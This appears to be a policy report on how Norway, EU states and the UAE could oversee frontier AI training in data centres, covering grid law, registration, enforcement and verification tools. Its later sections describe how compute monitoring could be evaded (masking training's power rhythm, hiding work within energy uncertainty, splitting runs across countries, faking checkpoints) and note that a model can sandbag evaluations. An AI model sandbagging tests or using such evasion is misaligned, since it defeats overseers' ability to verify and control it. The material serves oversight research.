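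The pause shows that Norway can delay data centres at short notice. But Statnett's reason was that large data centres can change their power draw so quickly that the grid becomes harder to keep stable, and a safety condition on AI models would be unrelated to that problem. Developers also contest grid decisions. In one case, passed to the Energy Appeals Board in NVE's *Oversendelse av klage på RMEs vedtak av 19. desember 2025*, a company that had lost its reservation objected that the regulator never examined whether Statnett could add new terms to their agreement and then cancel the reservation for breach of them. A grid company that added terms about AI would invite the same complaint and have a weaker defence.

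Since 1 July 2026, section 3-8 of Norway's Energy Act has allowed the government to order a grid company to connect a particular customer ahead of others when national security requires it. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) explains that customers further down the queue may then lose reserved capacity, generally without compensation from the state. The government cannot take away capacity that a connected customer already uses. It could therefore use section 3-8 to help a data centre it considers vital to national security, which could delay that centre's competitors, but the section gives it no general right to set terms for everyone in the queue.

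### Registration, chips and operation

Norway has regulated data centres specifically since January 2025, under its Electronic Communications Act and the digitalisation ministry's data centre regulation (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Forskrift om datasenter*, 2024). Operators of data centres of 0.5 megawatts or more must register with the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) before starting. They may open as soon as they have sent the form, without Nkom's approval, so registration gives Nkom no opportunity to impose conditions.

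On the Norwegian form, operators must state the data centre's location, the power they subscribe to, the services they offer and which Norwegian public bodies are their customers. They must also estimate what share of their electricity will go to mining cryptocurrency. Since Norway already requires operators to disclose this one use of their computers, adding a similar question about large AI training runs would be a small change to the form.

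Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added a duty to keep customer records. According to CMS, operators must keep up-to-date names and contact details for their customers and know where each customer's equipment is. They must also disclose information about specified customers to Nkom, the National Security Authority (NSM), the Police Security Service (PST) or the ordinary police under conditions that differ between agencies but mainly concern national security and crime.

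These records would be of limited use to an AI regulator. Regjeringen's *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften* (2025), the consultation paper behind the amendments, proposed that police could order disclosure when they needed it to stop or prevent an offence. NSM wanted the information to work out how far a cyber attack had spread. Training an advanced model is neither an offence nor an attack. The records also cover only the operator's direct customers, so Nscale's list for Narvik would presumably name Microsoft but none of Microsoft's customers.

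The ministry could probably go further without new legislation. Section 3-7 of the Electronic Communications Act lets it make regulations for data centres on national security and crime, including rules that keep customers separate. It might use this power to make operators report very large training runs, arguing that Norwegian security agencies should know when a foreign company is building an advanced model in the country. A duty to test the model for dangers to the public worldwide would be much harder to justify under this power. When parliament passed the Act, a committee majority also asked for requirements to be proportionate and unbureaucratic.

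Norway has little legal basis for imposing safety duties when chips are imported. Customs officers can record a shipment, but customs law serves mainly to collect taxes and keep out prohibited goods, so an import licence with AI safety terms would need new legislation. The relevant licence at this stage is the US export licence. Clifford Chance notes that US export rules cover later changes of end use or end user as well as the original shipment.

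Once a data centre is running, Nkom's powers concern its security. Operators must assess risks, control access, keep logs, prepare for emergencies and report serious incidents. If Nkom cannot get adequate answers through information requests or its own supervision, it can order an independent security audit at the operator's expense. In a crisis, it can order operators to run their services with staff and technical systems in Norway, which would significantly affect a cloud company that normally manages its servers from abroad.

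Some of these would serve AI safety directly, because someone stealing model weights usually has to get past the locks, access controls and logs that these duties require. But the duties protect the data centre and its customers from outsiders, so a tenant could train a dangerous model without breaching any of them.

Section 2-5 of the Security Act contains a broader emergency power. It lets the King in Council, meaning the full government, take the decisions necessary to prevent activity that carries more than an insignificant risk to national security interests, even if it is otherwise legal. The government used this power in 2021 to stop the sale of Bergen Engines, a supplier to the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. In an extreme case it might also use the power to halt a training run, but it would have to show a threat to Norwegian security. The power is a poor basis for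 routine rules because it was designed for exceptional cases.

### Expansion and the planned licence

A Norwegian registration doesn't expire, so the authorities have no chance to revisit its terms at a periodic renewal. They get that chance when a data centre expands and needs more electricity. Under section 3-8, even an operator already connected to the grid may lose its reservation for later phases.

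Nscale wants to build a data centre of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, in northern Norway, but can do so only if others leave the queue for grid access (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). In December it also acquired an option on a 360-megawatt project in the south-west that is still waiting for grid access. These plans give Nscale reason to stay on good terms with the government, even at a site where it already has all the permits it needs.

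A national licence for data centres would give Norway a clear point of consent, which it now lacks, and in 2026 the government changed its mind about introducing one. In March parliament rejected the idea, with the governing Labour Party against it. In August the digitalisation minister still opposed a licence, saying it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, although Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland already had stricter requirements than Norway (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge*, 2026). By November Norway had a new minister, and the government announced that it intended to introduce a licence (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026).

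On 3 December five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament agreed to ask the government to study a licensing scheme and work out several other measures (agreement printed in Sævold 2026, *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget*). The most useful of these measures for AI safety is a reporting duty that would give the authorities an overview of who owns each data centre, who its customers and subcontractors are, and what they use the computing power for. The parties also want the government to examine whether particularly important data centres need Norwegian owners and whether operators should set aside some computing capacity for Norwegian interests.

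None of this is law yet. *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* (Teige, 2026) reports that Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 11 December. As of November, the government did not plan to present the main principles of the licence until autumn 2027. The government is mostly concerned with electricity and national control. It wants to give priority to "socially useful" data centres, but the minister admitted that the category was hard to define. He thought most people would accept a data centre that runs health and tax services and reject one that mines cryptocurrency, but he could not say where to draw the line between them.

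Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for regulating a data centre by what its computers do. Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* reports that in March Norway's parliament instructed the government to propose a ban on new data centres for mining. BAHR notes that the resolution does not define "cryptocurrency mining" or settle what happens to a data centre that mines as a sideline. This problem would be worse for AI training, because a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day and train a model at night.

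The timetable could also leave much of the relevant compute outside the new system, at least at first. Projects that already have technical approval can still connect during Statnett's pause, and the energy minister told parliament that they could total 900 megawatts. Norway's connected data-centre capacity could therefore more than double before the government presents its principles. Teige reports that the licence is meant to cover existing data centres, with transitional rules. For Narvik, these rules and any promise by the state not to change the law may each matter more than the licence conditions.

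### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU already imposes safety duties on frontier developers, and Norway plans to adopt them. The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

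A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate models below it that do.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low for 2026 hardware. If each of the 30,000 chips that Microsoft ordered for Narvik in April completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ a second and pass the threshold in just under four days. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A fast run could be over by then, so the Commission can use the notice as a record of training but not as a permit.

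The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gives companies more time mainly for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment.

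The difficulty for a host state lies in the phrase "placing on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Finland with 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Its duties depend on what it does next:

- If it sells access to the model in the EU, it has the full set of duties. It would have the same ones if it had trained the model in Texas.
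- If it releases the model only in the United States, the duties for general-purpose models do not apply, even though every step of the training took place in Finland.
- If it keeps the model for its own research, the duties probably do not apply either. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models that a company uses purely internally, so long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

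The second and third cases have some exceptions, because the Act has separate rules for AI systems (products built on models) that can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. BAHR's *The EU AI Act* explains that the transparency rules already affect Norwegian asset managers for this reason. But those rules concern particular uses of AI and would not require the developer in Finland to test its model before or during training.

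The third case matters most for safety. A company that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research may be running the world's most capable system in a European data centre without any of the duties that European law places on general-purpose models. The Act still influences how most leading developers train, because they want European customers and will eventually release a similar model in Europe. This influence comes from the size of the European market and would be the same without Finland's data centre.

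An EU member state that wanted to fill this gap would meet a legal objection because, according to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. A government could answer that a recital is not binding by itself, that the Act does not cover pre-release development, and that the Act expressly preserves member states' powers over national security. The last argument is the strongest, but relying on it would push the new statute towards security threats and away from harms to consumers or workers. The EU's Court of Justice might have to decide whether the Act permits the statute.

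Norway does not yet have this problem. It belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most EU market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein once the parties have added them to the EEA Agreement. They had not added the AI Act by 12 November 2026, according to the Norwegian government's note in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and the government had not set a date for its own AI law. It had hoped to have one in force by late summer 2026 (Norwegian Government, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*). For now, Norway is freer than Finland or France to write a statute on training, though it must still follow the EEA's rules on free movement of services. Once the AI Act enters the Agreement, companies could cite Recital 1 against Norway too.

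Nkom, which keeps Norway's data-centre register, will also be the national supervisory authority under the AI Act, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*. This is a sensible choice, because one agency would then know both the data centres and the AI rules. Under the Act, however, the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, so Nkom would need a Norwegian statute to supervise training at Narvik.

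Judging by its aims, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would not close the gap either. The European Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, and the other EU institutions have yet to agree on it. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, it would make data centres easier to build across the EU, with the aim of tripling capacity in five to seven years, and ensure that they are sustainable. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) also lists reducing dependence on cloud providers from outside the EU as an aim. Because the Act would govern how member states approve data centres, it would be a natural place for a common duty to report frontier training, if governments chose to add one during the negotiations. But because it is meant to speed up and harmonise approvals, it might also make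 it harder for a single member state to impose extra conditions.

### Decrees and a state-linked builder in the UAE

In the UAE, passing a rule would be easier than applying it independently of the parties it covers. The country is a federation of seven emirates, and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both its president and the ruler of Abu Dhabi. When the Supreme Council of the seven rulers is not in session, the president and the cabinet can together issue urgent federal laws by decree and submit them to the rulers afterwards. As ruler, Sheikh Mohamed can also issue laws for Abu Dhabi, which controls its own land and natural resources. If he wanted safety conditions for Stargate UAE, he could probably bring them into force in much less time than Norway would need to complete its consultation.

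He would have little existing AI law to build on. As of 2025, the UAE had no general AI statute and relied mainly on a national strategy, ethics guidelines and a charter for the development and use of AI. It does have binding laws on related matters such as personal data and cybercrime. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) also lists the UAE among the countries that have adopted or strengthened rules to keep sensitive data within their borders. Such rules give a government influence over where companies store data, but they do not cover training a model on data from elsewhere.

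A 2024 Abu Dhabi law created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is responsible for AI policy and investment. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, chairs the council, so he has a leading role in setting the policy that G42 would have to follow.

This arrangement weakens some of a regulator's usual tools. A fine on G42 would mostly move money between parts of the same establishment. G42 would hear of a proposed rule early and could shape it or argue against it from inside the government. Other countries relying on an inspection report that cleared G42's tenants would trust it less than one from an independent agency.

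But close control also gives Abu Dhabi a tool that Norway lacks. Instead of passing a law, it could have G42 write safety conditions into its contracts with the companies that use the campus. As the builder and landlord, G42 could require these tenants to report large training runs or admit auditors, and could end a contract if they refused. Such terms would bind only the companies that accepted them, and the public might never see them. Tenants could also bargain over the terms, whereas they could only obey a decree or challenge it.

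### Steps of enforcement

A regulator needs several penalties of different severity. If it can only send a warning letter or order a complete shutdown, operators can ignore the letter and expect the government to avoid the shutdown. The three systems offer different penalties, and most of Norway's currently apply to security and registration duties because Norway has no AI safety duties to enforce.

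| Step | Norway | European Union | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | Nkom; for named customers also NSM, PST and the police | Commission, from the model's developer | The emirate's government, or G42 under its contracts |
| Inspect or test | Nkom can order an independent security audit | Commission can demand access to the model and test it | The same bodies, if a decree or contract provides for it |
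| Fine | Nkom or the ministry, up to 5 percent of the operator's turnover | Commission, up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A court or agency, once a law sets the penalty |
| Suspend | The government, under the Security Act, if national security is at risk | Commission can keep a model off the EU market but cannot close a data centre | The ruler by decree, or G42 by ending a contract |
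| Cut the power | Statnett, to protect the power system | None | The government, through the emirate's power sector |

The first steps are quick because operators in Norway must have a representative physically in the country with the authority and knowledge to answer officials, and the July 2026 amendments set response times even outside business hours. Appeals take longer, since a company can appeal Nkom's decisions to the ministry and could then go to court.

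Norway's fines fall on the data-centre operator and are capped according to the operator's own turnover. A company with annual sales of $1 billion would pay at most $50 million. The data-centre regulation lets Nkom consider the finances of the wider corporate group when it sets a fine, but the cap stays the same. Such a fine could hurt an operator such as Nscale, but it would not penalise the model developer, whose conduct an AI safety law would mostly be about. A new statute would have to make the cloud company and the developer liable as well.

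The Commission can go directly to the developer. An implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out how the Commission may gain access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it and, where necessary, forbid the developer to log what the testers do. According to Europalov, the Commission can also act before it formally opens a case if it finds a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious harm to health or safety. It could then block the model's release in the EU. The developer could still run the model on chips in Europe for its own purposes, unless a national authority had the power to stop it.

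Disconnection from the grid is a host's most visible threat and its least practical. Norwegian rules on running the power system allow compulsory disconnection, as NDI, the Norwegian data-centre industry association, mentions in a reply to Statnett. But Statnett has this authority to protect the electricity supply, and could not use it to punish a company for skipping a safety evaluation. Suddenly cutting off a large data centre is also risky. Heyes describes how several data centres in Virginia disconnected at once in March 2025, leaving a surplus of power that forced grid operators to reduce generation quickly. Backup generators would also keep some of the machines running for a time, and the data centre's other customers, possibly including hospitals, might lose services along with the company at fault.

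Norway therefore has no measure between a fine on the operator and a national-security order from the full government. A new statute could add one by letting Nkom order an operator to suspend one tenant's access to chips, or a cloud company to stop one customer's job, without interrupting other customers' work. Operators already cut off customers who do not pay, so they have the technical means, but Nkom would still have to find out which job to stop.

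## Safety duties a host could impose on a data centre and how it could check them

To stop one customer's job without closing a data centre, a regulator must know which jobs are running, who is running them and how large they are. The operator's billing and monitoring systems already record much of this information. With a suitable statute, a host could learn today how many chips a site has, who rents them and roughly how much computing each customer does. It could not yet confirm what a developer is training a model to do, or how much of the training takes place in other countries, if a company were determined to hide this.

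### Seven duties, from registration to suspension

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how governments could tighten their rules in stages. At first, companies would only have to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for approval, as they do before a rocket launch. A host could impose similar duties on data centres in its territory, starting with notification.

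| Duty | Who must act | What the host learns |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Operator | How many chips there are, of what type, and who owns them |
| Identify large customers | Operator, and any tenant that resells capacity | Which companies could carry out a large run, and who controls them |
| Report training runs above a threshold | Developer, with figures from the operator | The size, dates and location of each run |
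| Protect model weights | Operator and developer | How well the site could resist theft |
| Evaluate the model for dangers | Developer | Test results for a particular version of the model |
| Admit inspectors | Operator, and the developer for questions about the model | Whether the records match the machines |
| Suspend a job on order | Operator, or the tenant that resells capacity | Whether the job has stopped |

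A host can use a chip register to work out the most computing a site could do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of overseeing AI chips by how close they are to use, and put registers in the near-term group, which needs engineering work but no new science. Norway could add chips to its existing registration form for data centres.

Customer identification is modelled on banks' "know your customer" rules. The operator would record who owns and runs the customer and what the customer wants the chips for. At Narvik this duty would have to bind Microsoft as well as Nscale. In 2023 the United States issued an executive order that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but it revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari notes that a customer that one company refuses can spread its work over several others.

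The developer is the best source for a report on a training run, because it plans the run long before training starts. A host could require reports for runs above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or set a higher one. Belfield prefers advance notice, so that officials learn about a model before the company announces it.

The operator is responsible for the security of locks, firmware and the network, while the customer controls its own accounts and encryption. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A host that demanded the fifth level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, would probably have to help companies reach it.

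The model does not exist before the training run, so at that stage the developer can submit only a safety case. This is a structured argument, based on earlier models and forecasts, that the run is acceptably safe. Tests during the run are more informative. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest testing at regular intervals of training compute. The developer would save a copy of the weights at each interval and test it for dangerous abilities.

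Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The plan needs the United States and China to lead it. If a host imposed these limits alone, its data centres would lose their frontier customers to countries without such limits.

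### The operator as record-keeper, verifier and enforcer

Most of these duties depend on the operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes the operator's role in detail, building on earlier proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. It compares these companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding when the rules require it.

As a record-keeper, the operator would store data it already collects for billing and maintenance, such as how many chips each customer used, how long they were used and how they were connected. It would normally release these records only on a lawful request, but it might have to report a very large run immediately. As a verifier, it would compare the records with the customer's own declaration. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, for example, the operator would check whether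 the pattern of use fitted one large model better. As an enforcer, it could withhold chips until the developer proved it had notified the government, slow a suspicious job while officials investigated, or close the account.

A data centre operator can close an account much more easily than it can stop one particular model, because it generally can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A suspension order should therefore name a customer and a set of chips, or a job that the developer has declared.

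The arrangement also relies on operators to report their own customers. An operator that earns most of its revenue from one tenant has a strong reason to accept that tenant's explanations. Some developers own their data centres, so they would be both operator and customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the rules should cover these companies too. In Abu Dhabi, the operator has close ties to the government that would receive its reports.

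Research since 2024 has therefore concentrated on evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources: security features inside the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation. A host can protect informants by law and question people who work on its territory, but the technicians at a rented site may know little about the models. The researchers who know more are likely to work at the developer's offices in another country.

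### How quickly a training run finishes

The time a run takes is its total operations divided by the useful operations the site performs each second. A site like OpenAI's in Abilene, with 100,000 chips and roughly 200 megawatts, performs 10²⁰ useful operations a second if each chip performs 10¹⁵. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes just over a day.

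| Size of run | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | 280,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 2.8 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 116 days | 12 days | 28 million |

These figures are realistic, if a little low for the largest sites. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Using Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, that is about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, against 2.6 × 10²⁶ for the example. Epoch AI lists a newer site, Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, roughly four times the estimate for 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE. A site of that size could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

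A regulator that relied on monthly reports would learn of all these runs only after they had ended. The example site could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in less than the two weeks the EU allows for notifying the Commission. The host would therefore have to require notice before a run starts and find a way to detect undeclared runs.

Chip-hours offer a simple way to do that, since operators already count them for billing. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for operators to total each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. If the warning came at half the threshold, officials at the example site would have 14 hours to respond before an undeclared run reached a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or almost six days if the threshold were 10²⁶. The operator would have to exclude ordinary inference, because otherwise a busy chatbot would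 trigger a warning every few days.

Because fourteen hours may fall entirely within a weekend, the agency would need someone on call with the authority to order a short pause. The company could appeal afterwards. A mistaken pause lasting a full day would waste 2.4 million chip-hours at the example site. It would not normally destroy the developer's work, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from the latest one. The order should also forbid the developer to send those copies out of the country, where it could use them to continue the run.

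### What chip counts and logs show

An inspector can compare the chips in the building with the register and check a random sample of serial numbers. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran gives an upper limit on the computing done. If the declared jobs account for much less than that, the operator has to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

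Chips can also be moved out between inspections. A server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, though it does not show what the chip is computing. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years.

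The operator's logs come closer to showing what the chips are being used for. In one data set from a research computing centre, software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training 95 percent of the time, though no one there was trying to hide anything. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, trained on readings from the chips' own sensors, was right about 98 percent of the time, but its detection rate fell to 43 percent for the best-disguised training they tried. Such readings also pass through systems that the operator controls.

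### What power and network traffic show

A meter outside the operator's control avoids that weakness. Over hours or days, training looks like a steady industrial load, while inference rises and falls with users' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Their total power is similar, so an ordinary electricity bill can't show which one is running.

The rhythm of the power load is more useful for detecting training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent rate of false alarms.

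They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only one, greatly varying the amount of work in each cycle, worked well. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. The variation also made learning less efficient, so in small experiments the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. If that held for large models, a run that would normally take 12 days at the example site would take between 22 and 43, giving inspectors more time.

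All the power data came from a simulation, however, and other jobs with a regular cycle also set off the alarm. Data centres might also install batteries to smooth the very fast changes in power draw that worry the grid operator Statnett. Batteries would weaken the signal at the site's outer meter, so inspectors would want a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Sensors on individual chips pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. After they prepared the software for attempts at evasion, it detected at least 99 percent of disguised training for three of the four methods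 of disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method that needs no examples of forbidden training. Inspectors record the electric current while a chip does its permitted work, and software later flags any current that differs from that record. On one chip, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips separately would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to monitor a sample or combine the signals.

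The method can fail if the original recording includes some training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the software missed every sample from a run split equally between training and inference. It also raised no alarm on permitted work, so nothing would alert the inspectors to the failure. They would need to know exactly what the chip was doing while they made the recording.

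Power is a poor guide to how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden work an operator could fit within a given energy reading. Energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. It can do its declared work cheaply, let the inspectors assume an expensive version and spend the difference on hidden work. In words, the limit is

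hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in the energy of each + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy of a hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips, a deliberately deceptive schedule could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. Power readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. That upper limit fell to about 6 percent under added restrictions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work under known conditions.

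Suppose the example site can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. An operator that could hide 41 percent of this capacity would complete a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. If it could hide only 6 percent, the same run would take about 20 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than six months. Rerunning declared work therefore makes secret frontier training slow, but the operator could still complete a smaller run.

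Inspectors can also test a developer's account of its training by rerunning parts of it. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data it used in each interval. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculation on chips they trust and check whether they get nearly the same weights. Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁶ run would take 1,000 such chips about 12 days. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake intervals it never computed, so this method needs further tests of the code and data.

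A host could require a record of the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, to prevent a company from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, including a finished model's weights. The devices would store only a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data and check it against the hash. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

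### What a host could still miss

A host with all these tools would know much more about the amount of computing than about its purpose. Power use and chip-hours can look the same whether a developer trains a model on medical papers or on instructions for making weapons. The 2023 US executive order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. To check a rule like that, someone has to examine the data, either directly or with a program, and operators can't do this without the customer's cooperation.

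Dividing a training run between countries is an even greater problem for a single host. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, was technically feasible. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that training over the ordinary internet, on chips owned by many volunteers or small companies, was growing about twentyfold a year but was unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. The big developers are therefore the ones to watch, because they can afford private networks between large sites.

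Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that companies could split training runs to stay under legal thresholds, and that split runs are harder to detect and shut down. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP divided equally among eleven countries would use about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each, just below the EU's threshold. If one host stopped its share, the other ten sites would still have the model.

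A host could close part of this gap by making the duty depend on the size of the whole run. Any developer that did part of a large run in Norway would have to declare the run's total size and its other locations. Norwegian inspectors could check the Norwegian part, where a power meter might still detect the regular pattern of power use that training produces. Regular, very large transfers to other data centres would be another clue, even if the developer encrypted them. But Norway would have to trust the developer about the rest, unless it could rely on inspectors in the other countries.

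Thresholds also miss valuable work that needs less compute. A developer can improve an existing model with further training, use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem. A developer with 1,000 chips, 1 percent of the example site, could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training in a month, well under 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues limit most of their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, because smaller jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

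A training threshold does not cover inference, so a company could fill a data centre with copies of an unreleased model doing AI research and have no training to report. A host concerned about this should set a separate limit on chip-hours for the internal use of unreleased models. The operator could count the hours, but the developer would have to say which model it was running.

An American developer will often test its model at home and send the host a report, so the host needs to know that the tested weights are the same as those in its data centre. A hash of the weights could show this if both the testers and the inspectors computed it on machines they trusted. Any later training would change the hash, so the developer would have to submit a new one, and perhaps new test results. Even a genuine result may mislead, because a model can sandbag, or perform below its real ability in a test.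 *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) lists sandbagging among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

### How ready the methods are

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify an agreement to regulate computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can split training across small sites with little loss and the parties are rival states protecting military secrets. Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could evade technical verification methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

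A host's task is easier in some ways. It knows where the site is, its police can enter, and it is dealing with a company that has billions of dollars of equipment in the building. Several of the tools it needs are in Ansari's most advanced group, which contains methods already usable today:

- cloud companies' billing records
- physical inspection
- coarse power monitoring
- rules that require companies to report large runs
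- cutting off a customer's access

Customer identification and chip registers could be ready soon after. Meters built into the chips to count their operations would take much longer. They would need 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

If the host wants other governments to trust its findings, it has to meet a standard closer to Harack and colleagues'. Small-scale work on this has begun. Amodo, a hardware company that builds verification tools, describes a pilot in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The pilot combines network devices with rerunning work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing similar methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026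 to support such tools.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Companies have good reason to fear inspection, because an inspector who can copy a frontier model's valuable weights can give them to a local competitor or an intelligence service. The fear is greatest where the host has its own AI ambitions, as the UAE does. Sensors and network devices could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

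The lighter duties largely avoid this danger, because nobody can reconstruct a model from chip counts, customers' names or chip-hours, though these may be commercially sensitive. The danger matters most for evaluations and for any rule about training data, which require someone or something to examine the model itself.

A regulator could test a developer's model using confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that runs only an approved program. The developer supplies the model and the regulator supplies the test. Both sides can read the program in advance, and it releases only the result. The regulator's questions can also stay secret, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, a non-profit, demonstrated a process of this kind with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*,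 thinks governments and companies could use it at scale now.

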